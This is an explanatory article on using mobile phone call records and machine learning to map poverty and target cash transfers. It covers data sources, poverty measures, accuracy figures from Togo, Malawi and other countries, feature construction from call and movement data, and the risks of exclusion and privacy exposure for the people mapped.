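# Mapping poverty and vulnerability from mobile phone data: methods, accuracy and risks to the people mapped

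## Why governments use phone records to find poor people

Phone-based poverty estimation uses statistical methods to estimate how poor people and places are from mobile operators' records of calls and texts. Researchers have developed these methods since about 2010, largely for countries whose governments know little about household incomes. Since 2020, several cash programmes have used them, mostly in emergencies, to help decide whom to pay. Economists call choosing recipients *targeting*, and *phone-based targeting* means choosing them by a poverty score that a model predicts from phone records.

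### The missing income data

Governments in most wealthy countries can check recent income data before granting a benefit. Poorer countries mostly lack such data because so many people there work informally, without contracts, protections or reliable income. Informal employment made up 57.9% of employment worldwide in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Decent work and economic growth*, and covered nearly nine in ten workers in sub-Saharan Africa and the least developed countries. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, points out that a salaried worker leaves records of wages, taxes and insurance contributions, while someone who sells food from home or works on a farm at harvest may leave almost none.

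A census reaches nearly everyone, but it happens rarely and may not ask about wealth. UNFPA (2026), the UN's population agency, found that 35 countries held no census in the 2015 to 2024 round and that the share of the world's population covered fell from 93% to 85%. The UN Economic Commission for Africa counted 15 African states that would miss the round. According to Intelpoint's *Twelve African countries have gone at least a decade without completing* (2026), the Democratic Republic of Congo had secured $200 million from donors by July 2026 for the second census in its history but had not begun fieldwork.

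Household surveys collect better information than phone records do, but from far fewer people. In the best-known series, the Demographic and Health Surveys, one annual survey in one country costs $1.5 to 2 million, according to *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026) reports that the United States cancelled its contract for the series in early 2025, which halted more than two dozen active surveys, and that in some countries these are the only nationally representative population surveys. Fifteen surveys were under way in May 2026, according to *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (PRB, 2026), but the programme's main grant ends in 2028. Having fewer surveys makes phone data more attractive but also harder to use, because every model that estimates poverty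 from phone data has to be trained on survey answers.

Some governments keep a social registry, a list of households and their living conditions. Many of these registries are five to eight years old, according to *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes. Togo had no registry when the pandemic arrived in 2020. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) explains that Togo's last census, from 2011, held no information on wealth and that surveys had reached only a small fraction of households. But about 85% of Togolese households had a mobile phone, and the operators' records were up to date.

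### What a call detail record contains

An operator's system writes a call detail record (CDR) whenever a subscriber makes or receives a call or text. Operators keep these records for billing and for managing the network. Here are three invented lines, with codes in place of phone numbers:

| From | To | Type | Time | Duration | Tower used by A17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A17 | B52 | call | 3 March, 07:42 | 38 seconds | Market |
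| A17 | C09 | text | 3 March, 12:15 | – | Market |
| D80 | A17 | call | 3 March, 21:06 | 4 min 10 s | Hillside |

The lines contain nothing that anyone said or wrote, but an analyst can work out that A17 had contact with three people, started two of the three exchanges, spent the morning near the market and was near Hillside at night, probably at home. Over several months, thousands of such lines accumulate, and software condenses them into *features*, which are numbers, such as calls per day, that a model takes as input. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, a study of four countries, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) computed around 2,000 features per person from CDRs and, where they could get them, separate logs of airtime purchases, mobile internet use and mobile money.

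Richer and poorer people leave different phone records, partly because using a phone costs money. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, explains this to people in Malawi using two invented characters. John buys small amounts of airtime and rarely uses his phone. Mary uses hers a lot and often calls people outside the city, so the programme might judge John to be poorer. Blumenstock and Eagle (2012) found a similar pattern in Rwanda. According to Tan and colleagues' summary, wealthier phone owners had more contacts, made longer calls and bought more airtime. The same research found that phone owners had predicted spending of $1,725 a year, compared with a national average of $753, so phone records from that period largely missed the poor.

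These are tendencies, and some of them reverse from place to place. Wealthier phone users travelled shorter distances than poorer ones in Singapore but longer distances in Boston, probably because rich neighbourhoods are central in Singapore and peripheral in Boston. A market trader with little money might also make forty calls a day. Researchers therefore train a model instead of writing a rule in advance. They survey a sample of subscribers, link the answers to the same people's phone records, and train the model to reproduce the survey result, which is called the *ground truth*.

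### Maps, eligibility scores and measures of change

Governments can put the predictions to three uses, and good performance in one is weak evidence for the others.

The least demanding use of phone records is to map poverty by area. An analyst averages the predicted wealth of the subscribers who live in each area, and a ministry uses the averages to choose which districts receive aid. Averaging partly cancels the errors in individual predictions, but a poor household in a prosperous district gets no aid.

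A programme uses an eligibility score to rank individual people, then pays those at the bottom of the ranking until the money runs out. The *quota* is the share of the population that the budget allows the programme to select. Errors in these scores don't average out, because each one affects a particular household.

Measuring change means detecting that someone has become poorer, for instance after a flood. It concerns *vulnerability*, or exposure to hardship that can change quickly, such as hunger or loss of income. A family with a solid house and a motorbike can be vulnerable without being poor in assets. Aiken and colleagues had one wave of survey data from each of their four countries, so they could test only whether phone data distinguish people at a single moment. GiveDirectly, Malawi's government and researchers at two University of California campuses have been studying whether phone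 data can be used to identify people whose poverty deepens after a shock, with findings due in 2026. Without such results, the evidence doesn't support calling phone scores "real-time" poverty data. Eligibility scores are also subject to *model drift*, in which a model loses accuracy because phone habits, or their link to poverty, change after training.

### Who takes part and what each controls

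Mobile operators hold the records that every project needs to start. Regulators decide whether and on what terms operators may share those records. Ministries usually set the eligibility rule and own whatever registry exists. Aid organisations provide money and staff, enrol people and send payments. Researchers tend to make the choices that look technical, such as which survey measure to use as ground truth, although that choice determines what "poor" means in the programme. Subscribers control little beyond whether to apply and consent. Under GiveDirectly's script in Malawi, people who refuse consent or have no phone can be assessed by home visit alone.

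GiveDirectly's *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML to identify people* (2025) puts the set-up time for a programme using phone data at 6 to 18 months, compared with 4 to 6 months for its ordinary in-person programmes. Set-up takes longer because it requires regulatory approvals, data-sharing agreements and links to payment systems. The method is fast only once this is done, so an agency that first approaches an operator on the day of a disaster will probably be too late.

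Control also depends on where the records are processed. In Bangladesh the project stored and processed phone records on government servers. In the Democratic Republic of Congo the raw data stay on the operators' servers, and in Kenya the operator Safaricom is to process them in-house while GiveDirectly can still see the code and the model's performance. Processing records at the operator means fewer copies of sensitive data, but outsiders depend on the company to learn how well the model works.

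### Measures of poverty and of accuracy

Most projects train their models on one of three measures of poverty:

- An *asset index* is a relative wealth score built from a household's possessions and the quality of its housing. A family with three rooms and a refrigerator scores higher than one that rents a single room and has none.
- *Consumption* is the value of what a household uses up per person, including food it grows itself, and it is the usual basis of poverty lines in low-income countries. Five people who together use up $6 worth a day consume $1.20 each, below the $1.43 line for extreme poverty in the Togo study.
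- A *proxy means test* (PMT) is a formula that estimates consumption from traits a surveyor can observe. An invented one might start at $1.50 a day, add $0.60 for a metal roof and subtract $0.20 per child, which gives $1.70 for a metal-roofed household with two children.

A PMT can thus serve both as an alternative to phone data for choosing recipients and as the ground truth for a phone model. It was the ground truth in rural Togo, because a phone survey could not feasibly measure consumption. Aiken and colleagues report that their PMT captured roughly 48% of the variation in consumption, so even a phone model that reproduced it perfectly would rank many households in the wrong order. The other common alternative is *community-based targeting*, in which local residents meet to select the recipients.

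Suppose 30 people in a village of 100 are poor and the budget covers 20 people, a quota of 20%. The programme pays the 20 people with the lowest scores, and 12 of them are poor.

| Measure | Definition | In the village |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of truly poor people whom the programme selects | 12 of 30, or 40% |
| Exclusion error | Share of truly poor people whom it leaves out (1 − recall) | 18 of 30, or 60% |
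| Inclusion error | Share of selected people who are not truly poor | 8 of 20, or 40% |

Even a perfect score would leave out 10 of the 30 poor villagers, because there is only enough money for 20 people. Part of any exclusion error may therefore come from the budget, so readers should check two programmes' quotas before comparing them.

Two further measures describe the whole ranking and need no quota. *Correlation* runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation between predicted and measured values. In Togo it lay between 0.41 and 0.46, and since the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, the predictions accounted for roughly a fifth of the differences between people. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen poor person ranks as poorer than a randomly chosen non-poor one:

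AUC = Pr(score of a poor person < score of a non-poor person)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. If one poor person and one non-poor person are picked at random, a score with an AUC of 0.70 ranks the poor person lower 70% of the time. GiveDirectly reports AUCs of 0.61 to 0.72 for phone scores in Togo, Malawi and Bangladesh, which are better than chance but far too low to be certain about any one applicant.

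### From regional studies to cash programmes

The early studies compared places. Eagle and colleagues (2010) compared the United Kingdom's national call network with an official deprivation index and found that communities whose residents called a more varied set of contacts were less deprived, with a correlation of 0.73. Soto and colleagues (2011) used the records of nearly 500,000 people in a Latin American city to sort the areas around phone towers into three socioeconomic levels, with more than 80% accuracy. The comparison data were often poor. *Estimating Food Consumption and Poverty Indices with Mobile Phone Data* (2014) noted that one earlier project used coarse poverty figures several years older than its phone records, and instead tested call records and airtime purchases against survey measures of food security and poverty.

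Research in Rwanda, published in 2015, shifted the focus from places to individuals by linking each person's survey answers to their phone history. In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) tested whether phone data could identify the "ultra-poor" households eligible for an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan. They found it nearly as accurate as survey measures of consumption and wealth. By then, Togo's Novissi programme had paid people based on scores derived from phone data. The table lists the main countries, with recipient numbers from J-PAL.

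| Country | Use of the method | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Togo, from 2020 | Phone scores decided eligibility in the poorest rural cantons | About 138,500 recipients |
| Malawi, 2025 | Phone scores and home visits in the city of Mzuzu | 12,800 households |
| Bangladesh | Trial in communities that host Rohingya refugees | 22,000 households |
| DR Congo | Digital targeting and payment in Kinshasa; remote aid in the east in 2025 | About 280,000 recipients in Kinshasa |
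| Nigeria | Poverty maps chose areas | One million recipients |
| Kenya | Enrolment in areas prone to flood and drought | Starting in 2025 |
| Rwanda, Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire | Research on accuracy | No payments |

The totals overstate how many people were selected by phone score. In Malawi, GiveDirectly identified and enrolled 35% of recipients through phone data and the rest in person. If that split holds for Mzuzu, GiveDirectly used phone scores to select about 4,500 of the 12,800 households.

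The Congolese figure needs more caution. Mukherjee, Bermeo and colleagues (2023), in *Digital-First Approach to Emergency Cash Transfers*, describe the Kinshasa programme as combining digital tools to get around severe gaps in data. GiveDirectly's own phone-based system supported only about 50,000 of the programme's recipients. An account from Brookings, a Washington research institute, described the targeting as "quick and dirty" and as putting speed before accuracy. In the eastern conflict zone, GiveDirectly mainly showed that it could deliver cash to thousands of families without in-person contact.

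In 2026 the method is between the pilot stage and routine government use. Togo's platform is now part of a permanent safety-net project with $29 million from the World Bank, and Malawi's government has been working with GiveDirectly to fill gaps in its urban registry with phone data. The debate has also moved beyond whether the predictions work at all. Pritadrajati argues that average accuracy can rise while the predictions keep missing the same households, and that almost nobody has studied how people behave once an algorithm decides their eligibility.

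### The harms at issue

The most direct harm is wrongly excluding poor people from aid, either because their phone use resembles that of richer people or because they have no phone. About 15% of households in Togo lack one.

Exposure can also harm people, including those who never apply for anything. Call records reveal where a person sleeps and whom they know. Most recipients GiveDirectly interviewed in Malawi and Kenya worried more about their neighbours learning how poor they were than about a leak to the government. Removing names does not fully prevent exposure, because a map can still single out a village or an ethnic quarter. *Group privacy* is a community's interest in not being singled out in this way, even when nobody can name an individual in the data.

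People may also lose any say in the decision. A family passed over at a village meeting knows who was there and can argue with them, but it has no one to argue with when the decision comes from a model with 2,000 inputs. In GiveDirectly's interviews, most recipients needed several long explanations before they understood how their phones were used in the decision.

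## Choosing what to predict: assets, consumption or vulnerability

A phone model is trained to reproduce a survey measure, so the choice of measure largely determines who counts as poor. If a family is skipping meals but the measure ranks it as comfortable, a model that predicts the measure perfectly will also rank it as comfortable.

### How the measure changes the list

Take four invented households and a budget that covers two of them:

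| Household | Housing and possessions | Consumption per person per day | Skipped meals last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widow living alone | Brick house, television | $1.20 | Yes |
| Building labourer living alone | Rented room, no appliances | $2.60 | No |
| Farming family of eight | Metal roof, motorbike | $1.00 | No |
| Street vendor with two children | Rented room, radio | $1.60 | Yes |

A programme that ranks households by housing and possessions pays the labourer and the vendor. One that ranks by consumption pays the widow and the farming family, and one that ranks by hunger pays the widow and the vendor. Every household is paid under at least one of these measures, but none is paid under all three.

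Definitions have a similar effect in real surveys. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for ranking households for humanitarian aid, tested one ranking against two definitions of food insecurity, without any phone data. In a 2019 survey from Cox's Bazar, the Bangladeshi district that hosts most Rohingya refugees, 105 households were poor under a composite classification of food insecurity, and 538 were poor under a score based only on what people had eaten in the past week. The ranking selected the same 15% of households under both definitions, or about 508 households, judging by the error rates. Of those selected, 88% were not poor under the composite classification, compared with 48% under the food score.

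*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) found that, in Bangladesh, different targeting methods also favoured different kinds of household, such as widows or families that spend much of their budget on food.

### How an asset index works

Surveyors can record housing and possessions in a few minutes, but the analyst then has to decide how much each item should count. Analysts usually use principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives the weights from the pattern of ownership and uses no prices or incomes.

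The analyst first puts all items on one scale, by subtracting each item's average across households and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A household's index is a weighted sum of the results:

Index = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Each z is a rescaled item and each w is its weight. Software finds the weights that spread the households' scores as widely as possible while the squared weights add up to 1. Items that tend to occur together get large weights with the same sign. An item that households mostly own when they lack the others gets a weight with the opposite sign. The analyst interprets this common pattern as wealth.

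Suppose that 20% of households own a refrigerator, 20% own a television and 50% keep goats. Refrigerators and televisions have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and −0.3 with goats, because most goat keepers live in villages without electricity. The method gives weights of 0.63 for the refrigerator, 0.63 for the television and −0.46 for the goats, which produces these scores:

| What the household owns | Index |
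|---|---|
| A refrigerator only | 1.40 |
| None of the three | −0.17 |
| Goats only | −1.09 |

The household with goats ranks below the household with nothing, although goats are worth money. The index in this invented survey reflects town life as much as wealth. Analysts can build separate indices for town and country, or leave livestock out, but either choice changes which households are eligible.

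The index also has no units. A score of −1.09 can place a household in a ranking, but it doesn't show how much money the household would need to reach a poverty line.

### How surveyors measure consumption

Progresa in Mexico and Bolsa Família in Brazil, two large cash programmes, selected households with low income per person. The Food Security Portal (2025) recommends using consumption instead of income where most people work informally. Ghana's LEAP and Indonesia's Sembako programmes use consumption.

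An interviewer typically asks what the household ate over the past week, including food it grew or received as a gift, and the analyst puts a price on each item. Questions about soap, fuel and transport usually cover the past month, and those about clothes and school fees cover the past year. The analyst converts everything to a daily amount, adjusts for local prices and divides by the number of people in the household.

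For example, a hypothetical family of five eats $21 worth of bought food and $9 worth of its own maize in a week. It also spends $26 a month on everyday goods and $110 a year on clothes and school. These come to $4.29, $0.87 and $0.30 a day, or $5.46 in total and $1.09 per person. If the interviewer forgot to ask about the maize, the figure per person would drop to $0.83.

*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites research showing that survey design affects measured income and consumption, and that households can move in and out of poverty within a year. A farming family may look much better off just after the harvest than just before it.

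Assets and consumption would rank households differently even if surveys were perfect. Possessions build up over years, so a widow may still have her brick house after her income has stopped. A labourer with steady wages may eat well and own almost nothing. Household size also matters, because an asset index usually scores a motorbike the same whether two people share it or eight, while consumption per person falls as a household grows. Researchers in Sri Lanka have found a mismatch between asset and consumption rankings.

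The Food Security Portal warns that income and consumption per person may both miss aspects of welfare and food security.

### What phone records predict well and badly

The best evidence on which measures phone records can predict comes from the four-country study by Aiken and colleagues. They repeated the same analysis in each country, with the consent of the people surveyed.

| Country | People | Who they were | Survey | Phone records | Correlation with asset index |
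|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 528 | Rural households in one province | In person, 2018 | 3 months | 0.20 |
| Malawi | 5,469 | Residents of the five largest cities | In person, 2024 | 3 months | 0.42 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 773 | National sample | By phone, 2023 | 1 month | 0.44 |
| Togo | 4,345 | National sample | In person, 2018–19 | 3 months | 0.59 |

The researchers trained three kinds of model on the roughly 2,000 features per person. LASSO regression fits a linear formula and drops features that add little. A random forest averages the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no splits. Gradient boosting also combines trees, but builds them one after another so that each corrects errors left by those before it. The researchers measured accuracy on people they had kept out of the training data.

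The study gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers chose among the three models. According to the methods section, they picked the best model on a validation set and then measured its accuracy on a separate test set, which is the sound procedure, but the results section reports that they picked it on the test set itself. That would make the published figures slightly too high, because the best model's lead on the test set would be partly due to chance. The main text doesn't resolve the contradiction and refers to an appendix for the full procedure. Any exaggeration is probably small, because there were only three models and two performed about equally well. It would matter most in Afghanistan, which had the fewest people in the study.

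The results differed greatly by outcome. The last column below is the square of the highest correlation.

| Outcome | Correlation across countries | Share of variation accounted for, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Asset index | 0.20 to 0.59 | 35% |
| Multidimensional poverty (several kinds of deprivation combined) | 0.29 to 0.57 | 32% |
| Consumption | 0.09 to 0.54 | 29% |
| Household size | 0.13 to 0.34 | 12% |
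| Mental health | 0.01 to 0.23 | 5% |
| Food security | 0.04 to 0.17 | 3% |
| Income | −0.01 to 0.03 | Under 1% |

Phone records predicted lasting poverty moderately well in the better cases, but they barely predicted income or whether a household had enough to eat.

One possible reason is that phone habits change slowly. The number of people someone calls and the distances they travel may reflect years of work and family life more than last week's meals. Another is that survey answers about hunger, mood and earnings are noisy. If a share R of the variation in the answers reflects real differences between people, then

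measured correlation = true correlation × √R

If phone data had a true correlation of 0.40 with hunger and R were 0.25, the measured correlation would be only 0.20. Noise is unlikely to explain the weak results entirely, though. If phone data tracked food security as well as they tracked assets in Togo, at 0.59, R would have to be about 0.08 to produce the best food-security result of 0.17. More than nine-tenths of the variation in the food answers would then have to be noise. Whether or not noise is to blame, a programme can't rely on the scores to find hungry people, because nobody has shown that they work for that purpose.

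### How much data the models need

Ordinary call records provided most of the accuracy in predicting the asset index. Models that used only calls reached correlations of 0.11 to 0.52, and those that used only people's movements between towers reached 0.05 to 0.52. With all data types together, the range was 0.14 to 0.59. Mobile money alone gave 0.06 to 0.33, airtime purchases 0.09 to 0.32 and mobile internet use −0.01 to 0.14. Some of these data types were missing in some countries, so the ranges are not strictly comparable. Still, a programme negotiating with an operator has reason to request call and text records first, and to ask what each further data type would add before collecting it.

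The researchers also tested whether the phone models were predicting wealth only by inferring where people lived. They compared the models with a simple method that assigns everyone the average wealth of surveyed households in the same area. The models that used all the phone data did substantially better in every country.

Random forests and gradient boosting performed about equally well, while LASSO did worse except in some countries when there were very few people to train on. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 surveyed people, then more slowly, with gains continuing beyond 4,000. About 1,000 interviews may therefore be enough to train a first model, but they are less likely to be enough to test it precisely. If the Afghan study had kept a fifth of its 528 households for testing, a measured correlation of 0.20 would have had a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to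 0.38, so the true accuracy could have been anywhere from almost zero to near the level found in Malawi.

### Why accuracy falls among people who live alike

Aiken and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences between just four countries. Comparisons within Togo and Côte d'Ivoire are more informative. Models there reached correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 for the whole country, 0.33 to 0.51 for urban residents only, and 0.32 to 0.37 for rural residents only.

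Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that each person's measured wealth equals the model's prediction plus an error unrelated to it. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the predictions have variance V and the errors have variance e, then

r² = V / (V + e)

In a mixed population the predictions vary widely, so V is large. Among people with similar lives V shrinks, while the errors may be as large as before. The following numbers are an illustration, not data from the study. With e fixed at 1.78:

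- At V = 1, r² is 1 / 2.78, or 0.36, and r is 0.60.
- At V = 0.3, r² is 0.3 / 2.08, or 0.14, and r is 0.38.

The typical error is the same size in both cases. The model does worse at ranking people because the differences between them are smaller.

Togo's results look much like this. The researchers report that national samples improved accuracy by 20 to 70%, which fits the ranges they give only if Togo's correlation was about 0.60 nationally and 0.37 in rural areas. The resemblance is not proof, since the illustration's values are invented and the rural models were also trained on fewer people. But at equal sample sizes, the national samples from Togo and Côte d'Ivoire still gave better results than the samples from Malawi's cities or the single Afghan province. Earlier research on poverty maps made from satellite images also found that much of their accuracy came from distinguishing urban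 from rural areas.

Cash programmes often choose poor districts first and then rank the people inside them. An accuracy figure from a national sample will probably overstate how accurate that ranking is. Whoever commissions a score should ask how accurate it is among the people the programme will rank, such as rural residents of the poorest districts.

### What targeting should aim at

Economists are still studying whether aid should go to whoever ranks as poorest on the chosen measure, as the discussion so far has assumed. *Target What?*, a November working paper by Hanna, Breza and colleagues (2026), examines the foundations of poverty targeting, and other recent research proposes several alternatives to a simple ranking.

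A programme could try to reduce the depth of poverty instead of counting how many poor people it reaches. A proxy means test predicts consumption, but *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) notes that this has no formal link to minimising the welfare that people lose through poverty. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* starts from such a loss. For a person with income y who receives a transfer t, under a poverty line z, the remaining loss is

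(z − y − t)², or zero if the person is at or above the line

Suppose the poverty line is $1.50 a day and three people live on $0.60, $0.90 and $1.30. Before any transfer, their losses, measured as the square of each person's gap below the line, are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04. Missing the poorest person is therefore about 20 times as bad as missing the least poor, although both count equally in exclusion error. With $0.70 a day to spend and perfect information, the best plan gives $0.50 to the first person and $0.20 to the second. Both then have $1.10, and the third person gets nothing despite being below the line. The same plan is best if the gap is raised to any other power above one.

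Real programmes have only noisy estimates of y, so they will pay some people too much and miss others. They also need a measure in money to calculate such payments. If they use an asset index, they must first convert its scores into consumption, which adds more error.

Another possible aim is to pay the people whom the money would help most. These may not be the most deprived people, because the very poorest may sometimes lack the skills or circumstances to make full use of a transfer. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) used data from a charity's cash programme in Kenya to train models that predicted both how deprived each household was and how much it would gain. They found that choosing households by deprivation alone was generally not the best policy, even for a government that cared strongly about redistribution.

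That finding doesn't justify passing over the poorest wherever a model predicts they will gain less. It comes from one programme, and it depends on which gains count and how much weight a government gives them. Haushofer and colleagues also needed evidence from a programme that had already paid people, which a new scheme won't have. Attempts to measure a programme's effects from phone records have so far failed, so the records can't yet replace that evidence.

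Programmes also have to choose whether to target lasting or temporary poverty. Alatas, Banerjee, Hanna and Olken, who treat the two separately in an International Growth Centre chapter (2025), give the United States as an example of a country with records for both. It used previous years' tax returns to decide who received pandemic aid, and payroll tax records can show when someone has lost a job. Governments of largely informal economies have neither kind of record for most people. A phone score trained on assets could be an imperfect substitute for past tax returns, but not for payroll records.

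Asking neighbours may not fill that gap. In *How much do our neighbors really know?*, Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2026) ran an experiment in Central Java in which residents ranked others in their community by welfare. They compared the rankings with measures that varied in their sensitivity to temporary shocks, and found little evidence that local knowledge reflected such shocks better. A programme meant to help people after a sudden loss may therefore have to ask them directly about recent meals, work and illness.

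### What a "vulnerability" map can claim

Suppose a ministry receives a phone-based map titled "Vulnerability", made with a model trained on an asset index. The map estimates where phone subscribers own little. That can help the ministry decide where to look for long-term poverty, if someone has checked the area averages against a separate survey. A more accurate title would be "Predicted asset wealth of phone subscribers", with the date of the survey.

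The map can't show where people are hungry, distressed or newly out of work. To make a claim about hunger, its designers would need to train the model on food-security answers and test it on places left out of the training. Area averages might be more accurate than the individual correlations of 0.04 to 0.17 suggest, because some errors cancel out, but errors that a whole district shares don't. If a drought leaves everyone in a district hungry and they go on calling one another as before, the average will miss the hunger too.

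Showing that an area has become more vulnerable requires at least two rounds of surveys, with phone records from both periods, to test whether the predictions change when people's circumstances do. Using this month's phone records doesn't remove that need, because a model trained on possessions in 2024 still predicts possessions.

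## Turning phone records into measures of behaviour and social networks

Once analysts have used a survey to decide what a model should predict, they turn each subscriber's raw records into features. Nearly every phone pattern associated with wealth can also have other causes, so analysts should consider what each feature measures.

### Calls, airtime and money

The most basic features are counts of a person's calls and texts and total call minutes, broken down by hour and weekday. Heavy use may be a sign of wealth. Frias-Martinez and Virseda, as summarised by Tan and colleagues, matched the records of more than 10 million subscribers in a Latin American country to census data and found more intensive phone use in better-off areas. But Eagle, Macy and Claxton (2010), in *Network Diversity and Economic Development*, found the reverse in the United Kingdom, where a community's call volume correlated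 at −0.33 with its prosperity. Where almost anyone can afford a call, volume may depend more on age, work or free time.

The timing of calls is just as ambiguous. Someone who calls only in the evening could be an office worker or someone whose tariff is cheaper after six. The direction of calls looks more promising but is also ambiguous. The caller usually pays, so a person short of credit may wait for others to ring, but a plumber who takes bookings by phone also receives more calls than he makes.

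Airtime purchases come closer to a record of spending. Gutierrez, Krings and Blondel (2013), in *Evaluating socio-economic state of a country analyzing airtime credit and mobile phone datasets*, used them as a proxy for wealth in Côte d'Ivoire, assuming that richer people can pay more at once. Suppose two people each spend $4 a month on airtime, one in a single purchase and the other in eight purchases of 50 cents. The second person may never have $4 to spare, or may live next to a kiosk and buy whenever the operator offers a bonus. *Big Data for Social Sciences* (2017) notes that researchers have struggled to validate the link between airtime purchases and socioeconomic status against reliable outside data. It suggests handset type as another possible indicator.

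Mobile data logs record how many megabytes a person uses. High use may indicate that the person has a smartphone and can afford mobile data, but background app updates can also cause it, and a wealthy person with Wi-Fi at home may use very little mobile data.

Mobile money, which lets people store and send money by phone, produces records of balances, transfers and bill payments. These records can be ambiguous, since a large inflow could be a good salary, support from a son in the city, or customers' payments to a shopkeeper. People with bank accounts may also keep their savings where the phone operator can't see them. In the four-country study by Aiken and colleagues, mobile money data predicted assets less well than ordinary call records did.

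### Movement between towers

The towers in someone's call records give a rough trail of their movements. Analysts usually take the tower that a phone uses most at night as its owner's home. They then count the towers visited and measure how far the person ranges, most often with the *radius of gyration*, a typical distance from the centre of the recorded positions:

r = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

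Here n is the number of records, and each d is the distance between one recorded position and the average of them all.

Suppose Esther and Paul each make ten calls. Esther makes five at home and five at a market 2 km away. Her average position is halfway between, every record lies 1 km from it, and her radius is 1 km. Paul makes eight calls at home and two in a town 20 km away, which puts his average position 4 km from home:

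r = √[(8 × 4² + 2 × 16²) / 10] = √64 = 8 km

Someone who travels widely may be a prosperous trader with a motorbike or a labourer who can't find work near his village, and the evidence linking travel range to wealth is mixed. Frias-Martinez and Virseda found a strong positive link between range and socioeconomic level, but the link ran in opposite directions in Singapore and Boston. Leo, Fleury and colleagues (*Socioeconomic correlations and stratification in social-communication networks*, 2016) found that poorer people in Mexico more often had short commutes, while the richest tended to live either very close to work or very far from it.

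Tan and colleagues describe a study of France in which the variety of people's trips was much more closely related to income and deprivation than the distance they travelled was. In Singapore and Boston, however, the variety of people's activities hardly differed between rich and poor.

A call record appears only when someone uses the phone, so the record of their movements has gaps. Leo and colleagues could find both a home and a workplace for only 94,355 of the 992,538 people in their data, because they required at least ten records at each place. Someone who calls twice a week will seem to move less than someone who calls every hour, even if the two travel the same route. Operators also hold signalling data, which include idle phones, sometimes logged every 15 to 30 minutes. Using these data would reduce the bias but reveal far more about everyone's movements.

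### How evenly people spread their calls

Sociologists have long argued that news of jobs and customers tends to come from outside a person's close circle. Eagle and colleagues looked for signs of this in how people divide their calls among their contacts, using *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a set of shares is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

Each p is the share of calls that goes to one contact, and k is the number of contacts. Dividing by the largest value that H could take gives a score between 0 and 1:

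D = H / log k

Take four invented people who each make 20 calls, with logarithms to base 2:

| Person | Calls to each contact | H | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Daniel | 17, 1, 1, 1 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Ruth | 10, 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Samuel | 20 | 0 | Undefined |

For Grace, every share is ¼ and log ¼ is −2, so H is 4 × ¼ × 2, or 2. Samuel makes all his calls to one person, so his H is 0. But log 1 is also 0, so his D would be 0 divided by 0. An analyst has to give him an arbitrary D or leave him out, and people with a single contact may well be among the poorest subscribers.

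Ruth has half as many contacts as Grace but gets the same D. In *Network Diversity and Economic Development: a Comment*, Bruggeman (2010) objected that the score measures how evenly people divide their calls, not how many contacts they have or whether those contacts know one another. Bruggeman later withdrew the comment, but this objection follows from the formula. An even spread is also not always a good sign. Among 417 fields of US patenting, Bruggeman found a correlation of −0.22 between evenness and success, perhaps because inventors gain from specialising. In phone records, a high score could belong to a well-connected trader or to someone asking one relative after another for help.

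Two open-source tools compute most of these features. Bandicoot, a Python toolkit, takes one person's records and returns call counts and durations, the share of activity at night, the entropy of contacts, the number of towers used and the radius of gyration. *D4D-Senegal* (de Montjoye, Smoreda and colleagues, 2014) describes a research release that included Bandicoot indicators for about 300,000 randomly chosen customers of the operator Orange. Cider, a newer library designed for aid programmes, computes similar features for whole subscriber bases and adds top-ups, mobile data and mobile money. It also includes code for training and checking poverty models.

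### Building the call graph

Entropy describes one person's calls. To study how people connect, researchers turn all of an operator's records into a graph in which each phone number is a node and a link joins two numbers that have been in contact. They first have to decide which calls to count, since the raw records include wrong numbers, call centres and advertisers.

*A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (Blondel, Decuyper and Krings, 2015) describes one team that kept a link between two people only if each had called the other and they had made at least six calls in six months. This rule removed a large fraction of the links but few of the calls. In another dataset, phone numbers had up to 30,000 contacts, but at most about 150 after researchers kept only two-way links.

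Filters that require calls or texts in both directions can remove poor people along with call centres. Someone who receives calls but can't afford to return them has no two-way links. Leo and colleagues repeatedly deleted every number that, over 21 months, had either made no calls or texts or received none, which reduced their graph from 111.7 million users to 82.5 million. Many of the deleted numbers were probably not people, but the rule would also delete a subscriber who never had credit to call or text.

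The simplest network measure is *degree*, the number of contacts a person has. *Tie strength* is usually the number of calls or minutes between two people. *Overlap* measures how far two people's circles coincide:

overlap = n / [(a − 1) + (b − 1) − n]

The two people have a and b contacts, counting each other, and share n of them. If Anna has five contacts, Brian has four and they share two, their overlap is 2 / (4 + 3 − 2), or 0.4.

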